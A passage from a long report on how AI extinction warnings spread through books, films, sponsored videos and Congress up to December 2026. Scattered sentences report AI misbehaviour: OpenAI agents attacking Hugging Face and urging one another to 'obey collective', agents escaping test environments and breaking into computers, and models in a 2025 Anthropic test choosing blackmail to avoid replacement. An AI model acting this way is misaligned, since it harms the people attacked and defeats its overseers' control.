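MIRI treated the launch as a campaign. It gathered endorsements from Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon also endorsed the book. MIRI also wrote discussion questions for reading groups and said it might supply them with copies, according to its *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). The authors gave interviews to Sam Harris, Ezra Klein and the YouTube presenter Hank Green, among others, and MIRI later gave away 1,000 e-books.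 Both announcements quote an early reader who wants to stand over "every political and corporate leader in the world" until they have read the book. The authors evidently still hoped to reach elites, and they write in the book that they hope to rally "key decision-makers and regular people".

### Sales and reviews

The book reached number 7 on the New York Times bestseller list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The rank compares one week's sales with those of other books, so it doesn't show how many people bought or finished the book. One commenter on the post noted how few Amazon reviews the book had and asked what the ranking meant. Preorders had reportedly reached about 5,000 at one point before publication. MIRI's review of its year gives the rank, the interviews and the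 endorsements, but not the number of copies sold.

MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million. It raised about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this the strongest fundraising result in MIRI's history, though it was about 56% of the target. The book's losses make it hard to argue that the authors wrote it for the royalties. But MIRI now asks donors to fund its public warnings about AI, so it could still benefit financially from a book that frightened people.

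Critics were sharply divided, as MIRI acknowledges. The encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists praise in the Guardian, the Spectator and the San Francisco Chronicle and hostile reviews in the New York Times and the Atlantic. The most useful criticism is in *More Was Possible* by Collier, who already knew the subject. Collier finds the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that are never fully explained. These two judgments may be connected, because leaving out steps makes an argument easier to read. Tim Urban's essays and Sam Harris's talk had gained readers and viewers in the same way. MIRI put a large supplement online, but newcomers won't look there for a missing step unless they know it is missing.

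MIRI reports that strangers and friends seem more aware of the danger since the book came out, and that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. But people who talk to MIRI are not a random sample, and politicians have reason to be polite to an author. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effects, and at the end of 2025 it still wanted someone to work out which of its arguments were having any effect.

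### *The AI Doc*

The documentary began with calls to Tristan Harris, who appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film about the harms of social media. Harris told Shapira that people inside AI laboratories called him around the time ChatGPT came out and asked him to help wake up the public. He suggested a film to friends who had won Oscars for making *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. He wanted to reach people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas, who mostly know AI as a friendly chatbot and find the technical debate hard to follow.

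Daniel Roher, who had made a documentary about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell and put himself at its centre. In it, his wife is six months pregnant, and he asks experts whether this is a terrible time to have a child. Harris replies that he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. The remark is frightening, but it is evidence only of what some of his acquaintances believe, and people who expect AI to be harmless are unlikely to choose to work on its risks.

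The producer Ted Tremper persuaded Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and dozens of other industry figures to give interviews for the film. The cast listed in Apple TV's *The AI Doc* also includes Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky, the technology optimist Peter Diamandis and Deborah Raji, who studies the harms of existing AI systems. A film database's entry, *The AI Doc*, adds Bengio and the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of claims that language models understand anything. Some of the cast therefore reject Yudkowsky's conclusion because they expect enormous benefits from AI, and others because they think it is overrated. MIRI had no part in the production, although two of its staff gave interviews, according to 4o4-ai's summary of its newsletter, *MIRI Newsletter 125*.

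The people behind the film didn't all want audiences to draw the same lesson. "Don't listen to people who make bold proclamations," Roher said in an interview that Turner quotes in *The AI Doc*. Harris made a fairly bold one himself when he told Shapira there was a better than 50% chance of what he called "the bad future" if the world did not change course. The film's subtitle, *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, is compatible with both views.

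*The AI Doc* opened at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and in American cinemas on 27 March. It took $1,271,825 at the domestic box office, about half of it in the opening weekend, according to The Numbers. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 admissions. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted 5.8 million YouTube views of the trailer, or about 55 for every ticket. Few people in Kansas can have seen the film in a cinema, though these figures leave out everyone who watched it at home. Shapira says *The Social Dilemma* reached 100 million people, but Netflix subscribers could watch that film without buying a ticket.

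Apple TV's listing counts 49 favourable reviews of the film out of 57, but a critic can admire a documentary without coming out afraid. Tremper offered better evidence of persuasion, though from only one viewer. He watched the film with his father, who leaned forward, said "Wow" and, in Tremper's opinion, "fully got it". Shapira was less sure that such reactions last, saying that many people agree with a warning, call it food for thought, and then walk away and let the feeling fade.

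### Paying people who already have an audience

ControlAI reached far more people by paying other creators than through its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million, about 225 times the total for its own channel. These deals gave ControlAI access to audiences that already trusted the creators.

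The Frame Fellowship supports creators rather than sponsoring individual videos. For eight weeks it backed about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate campaigners and a woman who had made videos about romance novels. It required that 60% of their posts concern AI's effects on society, but didn't prescribe a conclusion. A fellow could meet the requirement with videos about automation at work, and Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly discusses AI and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women, many of them in Africa or the African diaspora, and she pointed out that these viewers might not otherwise hear from the AI safety movement.

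Tegmark's Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since 2025 through what it calls a digital media accelerator. According to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Not all of the projects mention extinction. Some videos with this kind of backing explain how researchers measure AI progress, or describe existing systems behaving in unexpected ways.

The fellows also got advice on how to talk. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who had recently appeared in a popular video with Senator Bernie Sanders, told them that expressions such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He had practised by telling strangers in bars, airports and taxis that he was an AI researcher and thought everyone might die. They usually wanted to hear more. Drew Spartz, who put the word "murder" in the title of one of his most popular videos, now prefers to tell stories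 about AI disasters because he thinks stories reach a more primitive emotion than news. These are sensible ways to hold an audience, whether or not the claims being made are true.

Viewers can discount a sponsor's message only if they know about the sponsor. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and shows viewers a notice, and under American consumer-protection rules, people paid to endorse a product should say so clearly. These rules suit a sponsored episode reasonably well but a fellowship much less well, because the money supports a person for two months and no single video is an advertisement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports who paid whom but doesn't describe what audiences were told. A useful notice would name the funder and state whether it chose the topic or approved the script.

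Creators who present sponsored videos about AI risk don't necessarily fear AI themselves. ControlAI paid to reach the large audience of Green's channel, but Green said in a statement that he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes all the views on AI seriously. He added that he is a very optimistic person and that the technology is very weird. He has also done unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

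### The price of a minute's attention

Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for the funding platform Manifund, wanted to know which creators gave donors the most for their money. The unit that Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed in September 2025 is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

**views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message**

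Multiplying the first three terms gives the time people spent watching. The other three are judgments. The audience factor is 1 for a random person and higher for influential viewers, up to perhaps a billion if the only viewer is the President of the United States. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has long made videos explaining AI safety. The message factor runs from 1, for what the donor most wants viewers to hear, to −1, for the opposite. A brilliant video arguing that AI is safe would therefore get a negative score from a worried donor. The formula measures a video's value to the donor, which may have little to do with how well it informs viewers.

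*Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, total viewing time was about 4.56 million minutes (507,000 × 27 × ⅓). The film's cost isn't public, but using the $20,000 prize it won as a stand-in gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. The forum post *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* gives a guess that Shepherd spent less than $20,000, and perhaps less than $10,000. A cost of $10,000 or less would at least double the viewer-minutes per dollar.

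These estimates set all three quality factors at 1. Using the same viewing figures, a donor who thinks the film's audience is four times as valuable as average would get 913 per dollar, while one who thinks the film explains its subject half as well as Miles does would get 114.

Abramovitch found that good channels delivered 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He calculated that a dollar would buy about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes of a person's time at the world's average income. The channels look better than they should because their totals are adjusted for quality and the alternatives mostly aren't, but the advertising figure also leaves out the cost of making the advertisement.

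The data also needed correcting. When the study appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, a creator who posts interview clips on TikTok complained that his score should be 389 minutes per dollar, not 18. He said the study had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten, and he wanted the cost to include only the $8,000 for his four weeks on a grant. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but insisted on counting the creator's unpaid weeks too, since creators won't work for free forever. That reasoning is sound, but scores that can change twentyfold when a creator checks them can't reliably rank creators with similar results.

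### Attention and persuasion

The formula counts every minute watched equally, whether the viewer finishes the video bored, amused or more sceptical than before. The TikTok creator's follow-up post, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if donors want people to act. It cites a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations, which made a video with ControlAI about how quickly viewers could email their representatives. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails. A polished collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, according to the post, produced far fewer emails.

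Emails are better evidence than minutes watched because sending one takes some effort, but the senders may have been worried before they saw the video. The small video asked for emails throughout, so it may have been unusually good at finding people who already agreed. The large one could have introduced the subject to many more newcomers, who might act on it years later or never. The post acknowledges this and says it makes more sense to compare videos with the same purpose.

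Another objection is that a viewer's hundredth minute of video probably matters much less than the first. Abramovitch replied that nobody changes career because of a 30-second clip, and that longer videos are much more likely to lead to action. Both could be true, since a short clip may make somebody aware of an argument without persuading them. The value of a minute would then depend on what the viewer has already seen.

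80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on using their careers to do good, has published an unusually frank review of its own channel, AI in Context. The channel's first long video, released in 2025, dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development with disastrous results. The team expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it got 8.9 million. The second video was about the time xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The figures in 80,000 Hours (2025) can be roughly compared with those for *Writing Doom*, though the comparison doesn't adjust for quality.

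| Video | Views | Cost | Share watched | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Doom* | 507,000 | $20,000, the prize | one third, assumed | 228 |
| AI in Context on *AI 2027* | 8.9 million | about $160,000 | 29%, measured | about 545 |
| AI in Context on MechaHitler | 2.7 million | about $174,000 | 35%, measured | about 154 |

The measured shares suggest that a third was a fair guess for videos of this kind. But the same team, spending slightly more, got less than a third as much for its money the second time. A donor who had seen only the first result would have expected much more from the second, even though it was a hit by ordinary standards. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would recommend it more, but the team saw no clear effect on views.

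80,000 Hours is unsure how much its spending on video achieved. It estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The first video cost 11 cents per hour watched, or between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. The team says in its review that it lacks good data on who watches or whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. It also wants viewers to act on what they learn but isn't sure what they should do. When a commenter pointed out that an admired video doesn't necessarily change the path the world is on, the team agreed and called this its biggest open question.

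Some viewers complained that the *AI 2027* video was speculative and alarmist, and one critic said it didn't make an argument. The last criticism is serious because a good story can make people expect a disaster without giving them any reason to, and they would have trouble telling a careful forecast from an exciting plot.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' hostility to AI. He has since started a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Other super PACs, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump, accuse the "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

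The charge is partly true, because rich donors did pay to build the AI safety movement and now pay for some of the videos. Two of the most important, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Viewers who learn that a science presenter's warning had a sponsor are entitled to ask what the sponsor wanted. Sacks's explanation of public hostility is less convincing. If extinction videos had turned consumers against AI, extinction should rank high among their fears, but the Seismic Foundation found it at the bottom. He could reply that the same donors also pay for videos about jobs, as the Frame Fellowship's rule allows, but people can worry about losing their jobs without seeing a sponsored video.

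The other side is well funded too, so it is odd to describe only one side as an industrial complex. Leading the Future, one of the industry's super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would need more than 80 years to spend that much. This comparison doesn't prove that the warnings are underfunded, because the accelerator is only one programme in a movement that has already spent hundreds of millions, and election advertising serves a different purpose from science videos.

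Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *AI 2027*, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too cosy with those companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Sacks, by contrast, thinks the movement wants to burden the industry. Anthropic responds that good governance requires closer scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

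Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute responds to the charge that the movement serves narrow interests by pointing to its new allies. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders all endorsed a declaration that called for keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. Loyalty to Anthropic is an unlikely explanation for their support. But their endorsements are also weak evidence that they fear extinction, because someone worried only about jobs or corporate power would want the same things.

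Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, objects to the money on both sides. She says it has polarised the field, so policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her objection does not depend on whether the warnings are sincere.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

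The dispute became uglier in 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and other industry figures blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, posts on a Substack account in the suspect's name had mentioned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

These are allegations, and the newspaper's report mentions no verdict. As far as the report shows, no court had established who threw the firebomb, what that person intended or why. Even a conviction might not settle the motive, because prosecutors generally have to prove what a defendant did and intended, but not which book or video shaped the defendant's opinions. An online account in a person's name also has to be shown to belong to that person.

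If the suspect did write the posts, they show that he knew of the book, but not that he agreed with it or that it changed his mind. Somebody who already feared AI, or hated the companies that build it, would be more likely than most to pick up a book with that title. The book also had thousands of other readers, and attacks of this kind are extremely rare, so having read it is very weak evidence that a person will turn violent. Showing that the book influenced him would take the same dated evidence as any other change of mind, and even then it might have been one cause among several.

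The authors ask governments to stop superintelligence by treaty and don't ask readers to attack anyone. Lehane's worry still isn't foolish, because violence can seem proportionate to someone who sincerely believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone alive, whatever the book recommends. Campaigners who use this language therefore have a reason to condemn violence clearly and often. But Lehane also works for the company that the warnings criticise, and it would benefit if people saw the warnings themselves as dangerous. An attack by a frightened reader would not be evidence for or against the book's argument.

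## How the warnings reached politicians and celebrities

By December 2026 many American politicians had said they were afraid of losing control of AI, and several had proposed laws to prevent it, but Congress had passed none of them. News reports tend not to distinguish between voicing fear, proposing a law and passing one. A senator who calls AI terrifying on television may have no bill in mind, and most bills never become law.

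### JD Vance and *AI 2027*

In February 2025, three weeks after becoming vice president, JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Two months later Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wrote the roughly 50-page document by guessing, at each point, what would most likely happen next.

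In the scenario, an American company automates AI research in 2027, with China close behind. Its AI systems design better ones faster than people can check them, and the newest has aims its makers did not intend. The story has two endings. In one, the company presses on, and its AI takes control and kills nearly everybody. In the other, the company slows down and manages to build a system that obeys, which gives the few people who command it enormous power over everyone else. Rodriguez and Cox, who count Vance among the scenario's millions of readers, describe the outcomes as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

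Kokotajlo then appeared on the podcast of Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist. Douthat opened the episode, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), by asking when Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, would be "fully operational". Six days later, Douthat released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), an interview from Rome, where Vance had attended the new pope's inauguration.

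Vance said he had read the paper but hadn't heard the interview with Kokotajlo, so the podcast can't have persuaded him. It did give Douthat a reason to ask whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know." He hesitated over a pause because he feared that China would carry on and Americans would end up under the control of Chinese AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo presents the same fear as the reason the company presses on and gets everyone killed.

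Vance didn't endorse the scenario's dates or say that AI was likely to kill people. He expected it to make most workers more productive instead of replacing them, and he sounded more worried about what chatbots would do to friendship and courtship. He also thought the Catholic Church could offer moral leadership on AI that the government couldn't.

Whether this counts as a success for *AI 2027* depends on the scenario's aim. The vice president left the question of a pause open, which was notable because officials in Washington had spent a decade treating almost every new technology as a contest with China. But if the scenario was meant to make a pause look safer than a race, nothing he said suggests that it worked.

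Vance's later remarks make a lasting change of mind look unlikely. In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he is uneasy about some uses of AI and about people treating it as a person, which resembles what he told Douthat. The same month, according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*, he dismissed predictions of doom as something like a "Trojan horse" for regulations that would hurt the country, a view close to his position on extinction in Paris.

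### Bernie Sanders and the scientists

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, came to AI through his usual subjects, jobs and billionaires. In October 2025 his committee staff warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The next month he appeared at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, who fears both mass unemployment and machines that escape control. Sanders could therefore take up the danger of losing control of AI while still warning about jobs. He later made the popular video with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research.

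On 25 February 2026 Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI and robotics had begun the "most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). A month later he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop companies from building new data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. The first finding in the Senate's draft is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. But *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* lists the conditions for ending the moratorium as limiting climate damage, keeping electricity bills down, preventing job losses and sharing the AI companies' wealth. In June Sanders proposed a public fund financed by a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock.

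By September Bernie Sanders was asking for something much closer to what Hinton and Yudkowsky want. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied heavily on the attack on Hugging Face and quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We've found other agents!" and "We should obey collective".

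Sanders has explained his concern more fully than Vance. In a Senate speech that December, he said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people. He added that he was "not an expert" but listened to experts (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The scientists clearly influenced him. It is harder to tell how much of the change was due to them, because the agents' attack came between the meeting with Hinton and the ban, and Sanders kept citing the attack.

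### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

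The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That would have covered human-level AI, which several companies openly say they want to build. Their later announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies the ban to systems that exceed people in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

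The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would cover far more than the newest models. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or release one that was not already on the market. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

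The most serious criticism concerns a further list of six "precursor" traits. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, according to the sponsors' announcement, today's models can already automate research and break into computers, another trait on the list. By that account, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell.

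Sanders might not mind all of that, since he wants the companies to stop. But the bill's pause would leave existing products on the market, while its list, if Reason reads it correctly, would make it illegal to possess some of them. Reason also complains that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Congress could fix both problems by rewriting the text. It would be harder to answer Reason's broader objection that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Anyone who accepts the argument for existential risk will think the law has to act before the harm, since nobody would be left to prosecute afterward.

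Sanders defended his position in December by saying that the experts might be mistaken but he would "rather be safe than sorry." This is a good reason for a pause that does little harm, but a weaker one if the pause itself leads to deaths. When Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, called for a ban in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save him. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported the exchange.

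The other risk, which Vance raised, is that China might not stop. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That gives some hope that rivals could agree politically, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. Kokotajlo's team has since proposed such a deal in a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance and superintelligence arrives only after a decade of work on alignment.

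### Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck

Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump, hosts the daily programme *War Room*. In May 2025 he warned that AI would destroy the entry-level office jobs that people under 30 need to start a career. He also objects on religious grounds. One of his regular contributors, Joe Allen, covers transhumanism, the ambition to enhance people with technology or merge them with machines, and treats it as a rival faith. Bannon distrusts the men who run the technology companies and, like Sanders, calls them oligarchs.

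Glenn Beck, a radio host and Latter-day Saint, told listeners about superintelligence years before ChatGPT's release. He has warned that people may come to treat a machine as a god, and that its owner could influence what they think.

Neither man needs Bostrom's argument to reach these conclusions. A listener who believes that people have souls, and that a few rich men want to replace them, has enough reason to oppose superintelligence even if it would obey its makers perfectly. The alliance with AI safety researchers is therefore broad but fragile. If the researchers solved alignment tomorrow, many of them would want to build superintelligence, and Bannon would still object.

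The conservative opposition helped change what Congress did at least once. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a provision to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. Bannon and many Republican governors campaigned against it, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote created no new law. Opponents talked mainly about children, musicians and the rights of states, so the vote is poor evidence of whether senators feared extinction.

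Bannon and Sanders had united against data centres by September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Both attended an AI conference in Washington that month. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) includes a photograph of Sanders speaking at such an event, the Pro-Human Assembly, on 15 September.

### What a famous signature shows

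On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people had signed by its release, and members of the public later took the total past 100,000. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

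The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but not what anyone should do about it. The 2025 statement makes a specific demand. Its introduction lists many possible reasons for that demand, including people becoming economically useless, the loss of civil liberties and extinction, so someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy could still sign it honestly.

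Gordon-Levitt's comment when he signed shows how widely the signatories' concerns range. He welcomed AI tools that might cure diseases, and objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. Those are reasonable complaints about chatbots, but they have little to do with a machine taking over the world and don't establish that he fears human extinction.

A signature is decent evidence that the signer supports the demand, or at least doesn't mind appearing to. It doesn't show how strongly they hold the view, when they came to it or what p(doom) they would give. Some may have signed because a friend asked them to. Only people who already agreed had any reason to join the 100,000 members of the public who signed, so politicians can't infer from the total what share of voters agree.

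Even so, a cautious politician who sees both Bannon and Rice on the list may conclude that taking the same position won't lose much support in either party. Sanders's bill goes further than the statement, because he wants a permanent prohibition and the signers asked for one that could end once its two conditions were met.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the singer Sheryl Crow wrote on Instagram that AI had the capacity to eliminate people so that it could carry on, and begged her followers to make their leaders stop it. Maggie Rogers, another singer, reposted the message and agreed with it. Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, records both posts. Crow's fears are clearer than those of someone who only signed another person's letter, because she named the danger and the warning that prompted her to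 write. Her views on AI before that week are unknown.

### Ted Cruz, Donald Trump and the warnings of September 2026

Members of Congress responded quickly to Coxon's resignation. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called it one more reason to pass a bipartisan bill requiring an AI "kill switch" to shut a system down in an emergency. Hinton briefed members of Congress that month, and Sanders hosted an expert briefing for his colleagues. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up existing AI bills, citing agents that had escaped their test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

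Even Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had championed the attempt to hold back state regulation, told *The View* on 9 September that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly disturbing". He also recalled asking Elon Musk, on Cruz's own podcast, how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Musk answering 10% to 20%. Cruz had heard that figure months before the interview. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dates the conversation to January, while in the Guardian's account Cruz placed it in the previous year.

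That delay suggests that Musk's number wasn't enough on its own to make Cruz ask publicly for new rules. He did so after a researcher had resigned and the story had been widely covered. "We need substantially more regulation when it comes to AI," he told CNN, calling the warnings "scary as hell". The American Conservative suspects an electoral motive, since Cruz may run for president in 2028 and needs to distinguish himself from Vance. He may be both frightened himself and aware that his voters are.

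On 10 September Cruz said of future machines, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Nellis (2026), in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, took this as a case for letting the industry do whatever it liked. That is unfair to Cruz, who also said there had to be a balance, according to a fuller report in El Destape, *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. He reasoned that China was about six months behind, so if the government shut down the American industry, China would overtake it and the United States would have no means of defence. This is a sensible worry about weapons that obey the country that built them, but it wouldn't matter which country built a superintelligence that obeys nobody.

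Trump rejected the warnings, calling them a "HOAX" and a "sick conspiracy". When an interviewer asked about the danger, he said the government would raise the alarm and would always have something to stop a robot it didn't like. He assumed the off switch would work, which people who believe in instrumental convergence doubt. On 22 September he told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would get a new name, "super intelligence".

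A week later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety committee on each board, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. Tom's Hardware describes the accord as an undertaking to "self-police". The companies' AI agents had by then broken into other people's computers, and that embarrassment was reason enough for Trump to want the accord, whether or not he believed AI could cause extinction. The accord fits his earlier policy. In June he had signed an order that lets developers choose to show new models to the government before release, and his administration has ruled out compulsory licensing.

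### From the midterms to December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Voters also approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Giella's count. These measures changed the law, unlike anything Congress had done about superintelligence. But Tom's Hardware attributes the opposition to data centres largely to electricity bills, noise and other local nuisances, so the results should not be read as votes about human extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had already ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

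Casar began looking for a smaller measure that Republicans might support. Early in November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement. He then proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with RSI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had announced a similar measure in September as part of a wider bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

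| Proposal | Sponsor | Main demand | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders | no new data centres until Congress passes protections | introduced March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | in committee since September 2026 |
| Comprehensive AI bill | Khanna | includes a temporary ban on recursive AI | announced September 2026 |
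| "Skinny bill" | Casar | ban on recursive self-improvement alone | proposed November 2026 |

The narrow version is easier to explain and would not affect ordinary chatbots, but it would still be hard to draft. Engineers at every AI company already use AI to write code, so Congress would have to decide how much AI help turns ordinary research into recursive self-improvement. A limit set too low would ban normal work, while one set too high would let companies carry on as they are with a person nominally in charge.

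On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had just announced a halt to Anthropic's most advanced development, for fear that people could lose control of it. Sanders compared Congress to a health department that lets a restaurant keep serving food after its customers fall ill. His bill had spent ten weeks in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired.

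Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders planned to reintroduce his in January, when Democrats would take over the committees. That should make a hearing easier to get. But Trump could veto anything they passed, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need Republican votes.

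## What happens to research claims on the way to a mass audience

When Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence, his office quoted the messages of OpenAI's agents word for word. Most people hear about AI research through much looser summaries by reporters, video makers or podcast hosts. Many of the changes these summaries make are harmless, but some turn a test result into a claim about the world.

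### From blackmail to "murder"

In 2025 Anthropic tested what AI models would do when they faced replacement at an invented company, and the models sometimes chose blackmail. There was no real victim, but the result matters because blackmail to avoid replacement is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Because the experimenters set up the threat, the result can't be used to estimate how often models would do this in ordinary use, just as crash tests can't be used to estimate the number of road accidents.

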